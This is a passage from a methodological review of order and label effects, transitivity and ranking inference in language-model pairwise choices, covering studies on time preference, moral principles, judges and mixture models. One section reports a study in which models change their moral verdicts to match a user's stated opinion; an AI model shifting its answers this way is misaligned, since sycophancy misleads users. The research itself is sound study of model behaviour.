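The clearest evidence against the tie-breaking view comes from a June 2026 study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. It offered models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a sum between 100,000 and 500,000 dollars in ten years. Most prompts also set a deadline by which the money had to be useful. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the 30 models made the same choice in both orders.

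| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 6% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| 5 years | 6% | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 73% | 98% |

With a two-year deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 always chose whichever option was presented first, although one paid 20,000 dollars by the deadline and the other paid nothing by then. If the model had seen the options as near-equal because the later reward's size offset its delay, raising that reward from 100,000 to 500,000 dollars should have made it favor that option, but the increase made almost no difference.

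A defender of tie-breaking can reply that the model had no preference when the deadline fell between six months and ten years. It reliably chose the six-month option when the deadline was six months and the ten-year option when the deadline was ten years or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare this to looking up an answer in a table. The table may have had no entry for the deadlines in between, so the model chose by position. Position would then still decide only when the model's own value gap is small, but the gap would be small because the model failed to understand the question.

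Qwen3-4B, in its non-reasoning mode, behaved more as if it had a point of indifference. Its consistent answers favoured the six-month option when the deadline was six months and the ten-year option when it was two years. Order mattered most at one year, near the switch, and less as the deadline grew longer. The prompt states the deadline, so this pattern doesn't depend on using order effects to define how close the options are. The model was also consistently wrong at two and five years, choosing the larger sum even though it would arrive after the deadline.

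GPT-5.4 had its largest order effects with a 50-year deadline, which both sums would meet. $20,000 would have to grow by about 18.5% a year for nine and a half years to match even the smallest of the later sums, so the larger sum is plainly the better choice. Order still changed the answer in 27% of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became sensitive to order with deadlines of 20 and 50 years. With no deadline, Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first.

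These results refute the claim that order matters only when the options are close by any reasonable standard. The study has no separate measure of the models' own values, so it can't rule out that order matters only when the options are close by those values.

### Close options without an order effect

Near-equal options don't always produce order effects either. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of baby names, numbers and invented cities. They used about 200 pairs of each kind and presented each pair in both orders with 50 wordings of the question.

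Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini chose it 51% or 52% of the time. Opposite biases under different wordings could average out to nearly 50%, but these three models don't choose the first name as a general rule. The models used their default reasoning settings, which may explain part of the difference between them.

The same model can show different order effects for different kinds of close options. GPT-5 Mini had almost no overall order bias when choosing between names but chose the first of two cities only 39% of the time. Haiku 4.5 favoured whichever name came first but strongly favoured whichever option came second in the choice between sums of money with no deadline. A fixed fallback position for each model can't explain that reversal.

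### How many order effects come from clear cases

Even if order effects fade steeply, many of them may occur in clear pairs, because these can be much more common than close ones. If order changes the answer in 45% of close pairs and 5% of clear ones, and nine pairs in ten are clear, each group accounts for half of the changed answers.

Something similar happens when users disagree with a model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked recent models for 21 verdicts on each of 240 moral questions to measure how settled each verdict was before any user objected. They then had a user state the opposite opinion, and compared the model's next answer with its answer when the user expressed no opinion.

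The effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's verdicts had been split than on those where all 21 had agreed. But in the three models whose verdicts shifted most, the unanimous questions contributed about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. In Claude Sonnet 5, the opposing opinion changed the verdict in an extra 17.5% of cases even on unanimous questions. Some of these questions may have been less settled than they looked, since a model could give 21 matching answers despite a 13% chance of giving the other verdict each time.

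The same method would work well for studying order effects, though these figures apply only to user pressure. A researcher could use repeated answers to one set of prompts to measure how settled each choice is, then measure order effects on a different set.

### Labels with the order held fixed

Much less is known about whether label effects fade in the same way. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues renamed the options, most of the 30 models almost always kept their answer if the deadline was six months or ten years. Several model families changed their answer more often at one to five years, when order effects were also strongest for many models. Labels, like positions, may have more influence when a model has no firm basis for choosing.

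In the portfolio experiment, Option A always came first, so the measured biases could in principle come from the letter. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, so a preference for the letter "A" is an unlikely explanation. But they didn't report a test that swapped the letters and left the portfolios in place, which would measure the label effect directly at each value gap.

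## Does averaging over both orders reveal a ranking or create one?

Most studies that fit a ranking to a model's choices first average its answers over both orders. If position only breaks ties, or adds the same bias to every choice, averaging removes its effect and leaves the model's own ranking. But a model might follow one ranking when the options come in one order and a different ranking when they are reversed. Averaging could then produce a third ranking that the model doesn't follow in either order.

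When a model's choices look chaotic in a single order, averaging over both orders could either reveal a ranking or create one. Suppose a model values options a, b and c at 0, 3 and 6, being listed first adds 4, and the temperature is 1. A researcher always lists a before b, b before c, and a before c. The model picks a over b 73% of the time, b over c 73% of the time, and c over a 88% of the time. These choices form a cycle, although the model's values never changed. With every pair reversed, the model picks the higher-valued option at least 99.9% of the time. Averaging the two orders gives c over b 63% of the time, b over a 63%, and c over a 94%, which recovers the correct ranking of c, b, a.

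Now suppose a second model ranks x above y above z in one order and follows that ranking 90% of the time in each pair. In the other order, it ranks z above y above x and follows that ranking 70% of the time. Averaged over both orders, it chooses x over y, y over z and x over z 60% of the time each. This looks like a mild preference for x, even though the model usually rejects x in half of the prompts that offer it.

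We can't distinguish these two models from the averages alone, but we can from the separate log-odds. In the first model, the gap between a and c is the sum of the two smaller gaps. In the second, averaging the log-odds gives a gap of about 0.7 for all three pairs, whereas one fixed set of values would make the gap between x and z twice as large as the other two.

### Seven moral principles in two orders

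In 2026, Wasson and colleagues published a test that kept the two orders separate. They gave five models pairs of situations labelled 1 and 2 and asked which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles from moral psychology: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a woman sprays graffiti on courthouse steps (authority).

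Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote each pair at six levels of severity, with different situations at each level, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. The models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, with reasoning switched off. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so random sampling didn't affect the results. Reversing the order also changed each option's number, so the study measures order and label effects together.

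They compared each set with three models of choice.

| Model of choice | What it requires | Sets that fit, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | One ranking, with the higher-ranked principle chosen at least 50% of the time in every pair | 36 |
| High certainty model | The same, but at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 |
| General random utility model | A mixture of complete rankings, with one drawn for each choice | 13 |

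Only 0.24% of all possible patterns of 21 choices fit a single ranking, so 36 out of 60 sets is far more than random answers would produce. GPT-5.2's choices fit a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, and DeepSeek's did in nine. But six of the eight high-certainty sets were GPT-5.2's, and none were DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's choices often fit a ranking but only weakly favored the higher-ranked option in at least one pair.

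Fewer sets of choice rates fit a mixture of many rankings than fit a single ranking, which may seem odd. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor who chooses meeting places. The professor picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These rates fit a single ranking under the weak utility model. But if the professor draws a complete ranking each time, at most 10% of the draws can put the library above the alumni center, and at most 10% can put the coffee shop above the library. The other 80% or more must put the alumni center above the coffee shop, so 70% is impossible.

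When the probabilities are exact, even a small deviation can fail the mixture test. A model that picks x over y and y over z 100% of the time, but x over z only 95% of the time, fails it. At least three of the eight high-certainty sets failed, although each followed one ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair. A failure therefore doesn't mean that a model's choices are disorderly. The failure counts also don't measure how far the sets fell outside the mixture model.

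Position bias alone can also make choices fit neither the weak utility model nor the mixture. The first model in this section has one stable ranking, but its choices fit neither when the options are presented in the order that produces the cycle.

### How far the rankings moved

Six severity levels per model gave 30 comparisons between one order and its reverse. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or, where no ranking fit, the pattern of violations. This count treats one swap between neighbouring principles the same as a complete reversal of the ranking.

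In 14 of the 30 comparisons, the model had a published ranking in both orders. For each of these, the table counts the pairs of principles that changed places, to show how large the change was.

| Model | Severity levels with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed places, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17, 20 |
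| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

Near-ties would produce small changes like those in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. At the highest severity level, people's average ratings of six of the seven situations lay between 3.3 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. If the models would also rate these situations as about equally wrong, even a small position bias would swap some of them. However, nobody checked whether the models' severity ratings would match people's.

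Near-ties can't explain the results for the other three models, whose rankings almost reversed. At the highest severity level, Grok ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst case and an ambassador who jokes about his own country as the mildest. With the order of every pair swapped, it ranked the joke as the worst and the man's behaviour as the mildest, with at least 90% probability in every pair.

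Grok seems to have been responding to the situations, even though its rankings are mirror images. A model that always answers "1" could also produce mirror-image rankings if the researchers always listed the principles in the same sequence, because its ranking would be that sequence and reversing every pair would reverse it. But that model would give the same ranking at every severity level, and Grok's rankings differ between levels. In the original order, both Grok rankings in the table are also one swap away from GPT-5.2's ranking at the same level.

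Another possible cause is a mistake in matching answers to situations in the reversed prompts for these three models, which would make a consistent ranking appear reversed in those prompts. The raw probabilities are public, so someone could check. For now, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek provide safer evidence about order effects, and in those two models the order changed the result for few pairs.

### What averaging did to the moral rankings

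Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. For four of the five models, the averages fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last. None of Gemini's 12 separate sets had fit a mixture, but its averages did. Llama 4's averages still fit neither. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact, because averaging produced a clear moral hierarchy that was largely missing from the separate sets.

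The averages combine six severity levels as well as two orders, so order may not be the only cause of the artefact. Each level also uses entirely different situations. At one level, the sanctity violation is a drunk man propositioning everyone in a bar, and at another it is a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body. A model that judged every situation consistently could still rank sanctity differently at the two levels. Averaging the two orders separately at each level would isolate the effect of order, but the paper doesn't report those averages.

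If averaged choices fit a mixture of rankings, that is also weak evidence of structure. As Wasson and colleagues point out, the average of several sets of choices that each fit a mixture must fit one too, so averaging can create a fit but can't destroy one. For example, a model that always picks the first option averages 50% for every pair, which exactly matches a chooser that follows some ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. A strong position bias pulls averages towards 50%, which makes this test easier to pass.

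Averaging can either create or destroy a single ranking. In one paper's example, the first set of choice probabilities is 0.9 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.9 for x over z, which ranks x first and z last. In the second set, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which ranks y first and x last. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Research on people has mostly focused on averaging that makes consistent choosers look irrational. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, rejected that explanation for the irrational choices in their own experiment.

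Averaging over both orders also makes an earlier result from the same laboratory less reassuring. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choices between gambles. They combined the two orders before testing, and found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests. All 11 involved models tuned for chat or instructions, and Song and colleagues suspect that the tuning caused the violations. But a base model, which has no such tuning, would also have passed if it mostly ignored the gambles and repeated the same number, because its combined answers would have been close to 50%.

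Averaging did recover something real in the moral study, though. People's ratings of the same situations, averaged over the six levels, put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged ranking that GPT-5.2 and Gemini share matches this order on 18 of the 21 pairs. An average of pure noise would be very unlikely to match so well. The models' ranking may reflect the situations more than the moral principles, since people rated the loyalty violation as the mildest at every level.

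The paper also says that for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate rankings. A mismatch is easy to get, because seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways. The claim is also wrong for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level in both orders. DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ from one of their separate rankings by a single swap.

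GPT-5.2's rankings under the two orders are similar, so their average is a fair summary. If the published reversals for Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 are genuine, an average for those models would poorly predict the answer to any one prompt, even if it looked sensible.

### A test for more than one ranking

Chawla and colleagues, who attribute inconsistent choices to several coherent rankings, tested seven models on four tasks: picking the funnier joke, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, and saying which city has more people or which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw all 1,225 pairs in both orders, with four wordings of the instructions.

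Their first step was to test whether one ranking could explain the choices:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against the other 49.
2. Fit a curve that turns the difference between two items' win rates into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape, as long as a bigger difference never lowers the probability.
3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each as large as the real one.
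4. Measure how far the real and simulated answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. If one ranking with the same kind of noise on every item had produced the answers, the real and simulated shortfalls should have been about the same size.

Combining different orders and wordings could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of order and wording. The real shortfall was larger every time, in all 28 combinations of model and task. The size of the excess varied widely, with a median of 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. With this many answers, even a tiny departure from a single ranking can be statistically significant.

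The test rests on the claim that every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. As explained earlier, this isn't true when the noise differs between items, so a chooser with one ranking can still fail the test if some items are harder to judge than others.

One item in their city results seems to have unusually large noise. Denver placed 41st of the 50 cities in the main ranking fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, but third in two other fitted rankings, which together account for 41% of the choices. The paper takes this as a sign of several rankings. If most other cities kept roughly the same positions across those rankings, a single ranking with a very uncertain estimate for Denver would describe the answers about as well.

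Complete cycles would be better evidence against a single ranking, because independent normal noise around one ranking can't produce them in the true probabilities, even when the noise is larger for some items than for others. The GPT-OSS 20B cycle described earlier is an example, but it is only one triple out of 19,600. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that small samples often contain false cycles when the true probabilities are near 50%. A count of cycles that accounted for these false ones would test the one-ranking view more fairly.

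### What fixing the order leaves in place

Holding the order fixed stops two rankings from being mixed together, but it doesn't remove position bias. Chawla and colleagues numbered the items in each task and always put the lower-numbered item first in one condition and second in the other. The three-option example that opened this section has the same layout, and in it a stable ranking combined with a constant position bias produces a cycle. A simple position bias therefore also predicts that a single ranking will be rejected within a fixed order.

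The test on combined answers is better at ruling this out. If the position bias is constant and the noise is the same for every item, averages over both orders satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Most of the combined answers failed to satisfy it, so a constant bias is unlikely to account for all the failures. A bias that changes from pair to pair could be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't cancel in the averages.

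Label effects are another possibility. According to the published procedure, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair and kept each letter with the same item in every prompt. This isolates the effect of order, since swapping the items doesn't swap their labels. But if a model is biased towards some letters, the item with the favoured letter has an advantage in both orders and all four wordings. This advantage varies randomly from pair to pair, which is enough to break strong stochastic transitivity. The paper reports that its results hold after controlling for label bias, but neither test removes this advantage. The researchers could remove it by drawing new letters for every prompt.

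### The mixture model and its coin flips

To explain the inconsistencies, Chawla and colleagues fit a model with up to five sets of scores. For each choice, the chooser first draws a set k, and then picks item i over item j with probability

P(i over j in set k) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

where s_i and s_j are the two items' scores in that set. The second term is the logit model. The first represents coin flips: with probability α the chooser ignores the scores and picks at random. Each set has its own α. Chawla and colleagues included it because language models sometimes decline to choose, or say that they are picking at random.

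When answers are averaged over both orders, choosing by position looks the same as flipping a coin. Suppose a model follows its scores 60% of the time and takes the first option the other 40%. Taking the first option adds 40 percentage points to an item's chance of being chosen when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, an average of 20 points. If the model flipped a coin 40% of the time instead, each item would also gain 20 points. The fitted α is therefore an estimate of how often the model does either. The paper doesn't list its estimates of α, which would have been a useful measure of how often the model chose without regard to content.

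The researchers summarise each fit with an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how common each ranking is. Two equally common rankings count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as 1.4. On the runaway-car task, the number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The same method found three rankings in human answers to these dilemmas. The most common (59% weight) favoured children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favoured doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the most common human one.

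In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.00, even though the earlier test had rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking in all eight. Something other than multiple rankings must have caused at least those eight rejections. Unequal noise, label effects and a variable position bias are possible causes.

Better evidence for the mixture comes from its predictions for pairs that the researchers left out of the fit. Random letter effects couldn't improve these predictions, because the new pairs had new letters. The mixture predicted clearly better than a single set of scores on the runaway-car and half-life tasks. It had little or no advantage on jokes and city populations, even though the fit gave almost five rankings for OLMo 3 7B's answers about cities, so a high number of fitted rankings is not good evidence by itself. The comparison also left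 out a single ranking with unequal noise, which might have predicted some of the difficult items just as well.

Chawla and colleagues fit the mixture only to answers combined over both orders and all four wordings. If a model followed one ranking when the lower-numbered item came first and another when it came second, the fitted mixture could contain two rankings of equal weight. The order, rather than a random draw, would then determine which ranking the model used. Fitting the mixture separately in each order would show whether several rankings remain when the order is fixed.

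Another, older objection to inferring a mixture of rankings from choice percentages is that different patterns of choice can produce almost the same percentages. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which a person chooses between the same three pairs of options in each of 100 rounds. In one case, the choices in every round follow one of three transitive rankings. In the other, the choices form a cycle in every round, in one direction 66 times and in the other 34 times. The percentages for the three pairs are about 66%, 66% and 34% in both cases. Only the combination of answers within each round shows whether the person's choices were ever transitive.

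Birnbaum recommends analysing whole rounds, and reports evidence that people's answers within a round are not independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) object in *Reply* that his later tests of independence have unknown error rates. With language models, each comparison usually happens in a fresh conversation, so there are no rounds to analyse. A researcher could ask for several comparisons in one conversation, but the model's earlier answers might influence its later ones.

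### Why the studies disagree about mixtures

Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings usually don't fit, while Chawla and colleagues found that they often fit better than one ranking. The difference between their models doesn't explain this, because Chawla and colleagues' model is a special case of the mixture that Wasson and colleagues tested. The logit model is equivalent to drawing complete rankings at random, and a coin flip is equivalent to drawing a ranking or its reverse with equal probability. If no mixture of rankings can produce a set of probabilities, Chawla and colleagues' model can't reproduce it exactly either.

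One likely reason is that Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, while Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture to combined answers. When Wasson and colleagues also combined their data, a mixture fit four of their five models.

The studies also used different standards of success. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture could reproduce all 21 probabilities, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether it predicted better than a single ranking, which even an imperfect description can easily do. Both sets of results would follow if language models behaved roughly, but not exactly, like choosers with several rankings.

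Reasoning may also matter. Wasson and colleagues switched it off, but several models in the other study reasoned before answering. Such a model might focus on the people's ages in one run and on who was breaking the law in another, which would produce several rankings. The two highest numbers on the runaway-car task came from reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and others in which models that used extra reasoning tokens violated standard axioms of choice less often. The two studies share no models or tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of their other differences.

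Wasson and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test of whether averaging reveals a ranking. At each severity level, a model has 42 log-odds, one for each of the 21 pairs in each order. The test would be to fit all 42 with seven numbers, six for the gaps in value between options and one for a constant position bias. If the fit is good, the model has one ranking and the averages recover it. If the two orders need different gaps, the averages are a compromise between the two sets.

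## What happens when only confident choices are counted

A researcher can analyse only a model's confident choices instead of averaging over the two orders. If the model's inconsistency comes from near-ties, removing them should remove it, so near-ties can't be the whole explanation if the remaining choices still contradict one another. This reasoning is sound, but researchers usually identify near-ties by checking which answers change with the order, which makes it easy to mistake an effect of the filter for a finding about the model.

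### What each filter keeps

The commonest filter keeps a pair only if the model picks the same option in both orders. Others require a minimum choice probability, often 0.9, or a minimum lead in log-odds, called a margin. (The high-certainty model that Wasson and colleagues tested uses the same threshold, but for a whole set of pairs.)

These filters can keep very different sets of pairs. The table uses the additive model with a temperature of 1 and a position bias of 3 towards the first option. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a log-odds margin of 2.2.

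| Filter | Pairs it keeps |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both orders at temperature zero | Value gap above 3 |
| Average of the two probabilities at least 0.9 | Value gap above 4.4 |
| Average of the two log-odds at least 2.2 | Value gap above 2.2 |
| Log-odds of at least 2.2 in a single order | All except those where the second option is better by 0.8 to 5.2 |

Requiring a margin in a single order is the worst of these, because it keeps exact ties, which the model settles by position with 95% confidence, and discards many real preferences for the second option. Averaging the probabilities is too strict when the model is biased. An unbiased model would reach the 0.9 threshold with a gap of 2.2, but a biased model needs a much larger gap.

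Averaging the log-odds over the two orders removes the bias before the threshold is applied. This filter therefore keeps some pairs whose answer changes with the order. An example is a pair with a gap of 2.5, where the model would choose the better option 92% of the time without the bias. Unlike the other two-order filters, this one can be used to test whether confident choices still show order effects.

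### Why the surviving choices need another test

If a researcher removes every pair whose answer changes with the order, none of the remaining answers will change with it. This is true of any model, so it can't support the claim that order effects are confined to near-ties.

Some pairs also pass the filter by chance. A model that answers at random will pick the same option in both orders half the time. Asking about the remaining pairs again in both orders would reveal this, because the model would now pick different options in the two orders for about half of them. But repeating the questions can't show whether stable choices reflect a ranking.

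Confident choices can still be intransitive. Suppose a single coin toss fixes a model's answer for each pair, and the model always gives that answer with complete certainty, whatever the order of the options. Its choices pass every filter in the table. Three options form three pairs, which have eight equally likely sets of results. Two of the eight are cycles, so on average a quarter of the model's triples violate transitivity, and filtering removes none of them.

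This model also gives a baseline for two other tests. It picks the worse option half the time when one option is better in every respect, and its choices on some pairs don't help to predict its choices on others. A model with a real ranking should do much better on both tests. Its confident choices should also stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

Confident choices can fail such tests. With a five-year deadline, Qwen3-4B usually chose the larger sum in both orders, although it would arrive too late to be useful. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, found a more general failure. They asked five models to judge pairs of edited images and compared the verdicts with people's preferences, before and after keeping only the pairs for which a model picked the same winner in both orders.

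| Judge | Pairs kept | Accuracy in one order | Accuracy on kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.4% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| VIEScore (run on GPT-4o) | 63.5% | 72.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 31.1% | 49.9% | 36.7% |

Part of the improvement in the first four judges is arithmetic. If a judge's choice reverses with the order, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair scores 50%. Removing such pairs raises the average whenever accuracy on the rest is above 50%. But a choice that doesn't depend on order can still depend on something irrelevant. The verdicts Qwen3.5-Plus gave in both orders disagreed with people nearly two times in three, so removing the reversed pairs lowered its average.

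### Confident choices without cycles

The best evidence that filtering removes near-ties and leaves a ranking comes from Brocai and Becker's *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026). They had six small models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. People had already rated all the texts, so the researchers could measure how far apart two texts were without using the models' answers. The table shows how often each model picked the same school text in both orders.

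| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% |

A filter would therefore have discarded mostly close pairs, except with Gemma 3 4B, which flipped on more than half of even the pairs that were furthest apart.

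Brocai and Becker then treated every flip as a tie and looked for cycles among the remaining choices. They found none for any of the six models on either set of texts. For GPT-5.4 nano, about 47% of the triples of school texts would be expected to have no ties. If its confident choices had been random, a quarter of those triples would have been cycles, or about 12% of all triples. The published percentages fit samples of about 240 triples, so a true cycle rate of up to about 1% could have gone unnoticed, but not a rate of 12%.

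The absence of cycles for Gemma 3 4B means little, because so few of its pairs remained that random choices would probably have produced no cycle among the school texts either. However, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.68, almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano's at 0.69, so its few firm choices did track the content.

The models did violate transitivity in another way. In 4% to 29% of triples, a tied with b and b tied with c, but a and c didn't tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this as an inconsistency separate from a cycle, but the near-tie explanation predicts it. If a, b and c are worth 2, 1 and 0 and the position bias is worth 1.5, order decides between a and b and between b and c, but a beats c in either order. These ties are therefore cases of near-indifference, since a model that was truly indifferent between a and b and between b and c would also be indifferent between a and c.

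A third pattern is harder to explain. In 4.9% of GPT-5.4 nano's essay triples, a beat b and b beat c, but a and c tied. If the bias were constant, the gap between a and c should have been the easiest of the three to detect. The rate was below 1% for every other model. GPT-5.4 nano's answers varied even when the prompt didn't, which may account for some of its cases.

This is good support for the near-tie view in judgments of text quality. It is less clear whether it extends to choices about values, because people broadly agree on what makes a text easy to read, and a model can learn that standard from its training data.

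### Cycles among households and patients

A study from June 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients to treat first. The records covered 500 patients and between 325 and 698 households of each type.

They compared the models with a simulated judge that has one noisy ranking. In the simulation, neighbouring items are always the same distance apart in value, and the logit model gives the chance of choosing the better one. Let q(d) be the chance of choosing the worse of two items that are d places apart. If the three items in a triple are separated by a places and then b places, the chance of a cycle is

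(1 − q(a))(1 − q(b))q(a + b) + q(a)q(b)(1 − q(a + b))

The first term covers an error on the widest pair alone, and the second covers errors on both of the narrower pairs. If neighbours differ by 1 in log-odds, three consecutive items form a cycle 12.7% of the time. Three items spaced five places apart do so about once in 11,000 cases. Nearly all cycles therefore come from close neighbours.

Adding items to this simulation makes cycles rarer as a share of all triples, because the number of close triples grows in proportion to the number of items, while the total number of triples grows with the cube of the number of items. At the same spacing, 30 items should give about 11 cycles in 4,060 triples, or 0.27%, and 300 items should give about 120 cycles, or 0.003% of all triples.

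In the real data, the share stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models' errors don't depend on how far apart two items are, whereas errors from a single noisy ranking would. If this conclusion were right, it would be strong evidence against the near-tie explanation.

However, the simulation and the experiment added items in different ways. Each new item in the simulation extends the range of values, so most pairs end up far apart. In the experiment, Pokharel and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from the same set of households or patients. A random triple from a sample is also a random triple from the whole set, so its chance of being a cycle is the same whatever the sample size. The rate of cycles would therefore have stayed constant even if every cycle had come from a near-tie.

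Pokharel and colleagues report a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when a model's choices contain no cycles and 0 when they contain as many as possible. In large sets of options, at most about a quarter of triples can be cycles. Random choices produce nearly that many, so they score close to 0. The three models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triples were cycles. That is far below the random rate but above the rate of less than 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for their largest models.

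Several explanations fit a cycle rate of 2% to 5%. If a model had a perfect ranking but made errors on a share e of pairs, regardless of how far apart the options ranked, e(1 − e) of the triples would be cycles, so errors on 2% to 6% of pairs would be enough. More errors could produce the same rate if they were between closely ranked options. The order of the options could also be responsible, because the researchers chose it at random for each pair and didn't ask again with the order reversed. In this design, a model that always picked the first option would look the same as the coin-toss model.

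The study is therefore very weak evidence against the near-tie explanation, and it doesn't test confident choices. The researchers could run a better test with the existing records, which include a vulnerability score for every household and a nurse's urgency level for every patient. They could check whether the cycles mostly involve cases with similar scores or urgency levels.

The results are more useful as a warning that a model with more repeatable rankings can be less coherent. On the families' records, Qwen2.5-7B's rankings were more similar from one run to the next than Llama 3 8B's (a correlation of 0.93 against 0.88), but about 5% of Qwen's triples were cycles, compared with about 3% of Llama's.

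### Separating content from position

In October 2026, Żatuchin used the two-order filter to re-examine "AI-AI bias", the finding that models prefer descriptions written by models to those written by people. The original study had five models choose between the two kinds of description for products, research papers and films. Żatuchin also asked whether each model favoured its own writing over other models' writing.

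The data for 27 runs include which description came first. Żatuchin classed an item as content-decided if the model chose the same description in both orders, and as position-decided if it chose the same position both times. By this count, position decided a median of 40% of items, with a range of 8% to 84%.

"Position-decided" is slightly misleading, because some of these flips may be due to chance when there is only one answer per order. Repeating identical prompts shows how much of the flipping is chance. When Huang and colleagues did this for Qwen3.5-Plus, 10.5% of its verdicts changed, compared with 60.9% when they swapped the images, so most of its flips came from position.

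When Llama 3.1 70B chose between its own product descriptions and ones written by people, position decided 72% of the items. Over all its answers, the model chose its own text 63% of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than other models chose the same text. Among the items decided by content, it chose its own text 2 points more often than the other models did, so the apparent bias against its own writing came from position bias.

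Żatuchin reports Llama's rate after filtering as 83%, but this doesn't fit the other figures. An item decided by position contributes one choice to each description, so its rate is 50%. If these items make up 72% of the total and the overall rate is 63%, the remaining 28% must average about 96%. The 83% may be a mistake, since it matches the other models' average rate before filtering. With either figure, Llama had a strong preference on the items decided by content, which the unfiltered rate understated.

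The filtered rate is also limited because it describes barely a quarter of the items. Żatuchin recommends that future studies record the position of every answer and model its effect rather than remove the affected items.

### People who ignore the frame

Economists face the same choice when people's decisions depend on a "frame", a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, start with people who would choose the same option under either frame and assume they prefer that option.

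They give the example of a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. Suppose 40% agree when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out to refuse. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40% would agree under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. These two groups are the 75% who choose consistently, and 53% of them (40 out of 75) prefer to share their data. The other 25% follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they want.

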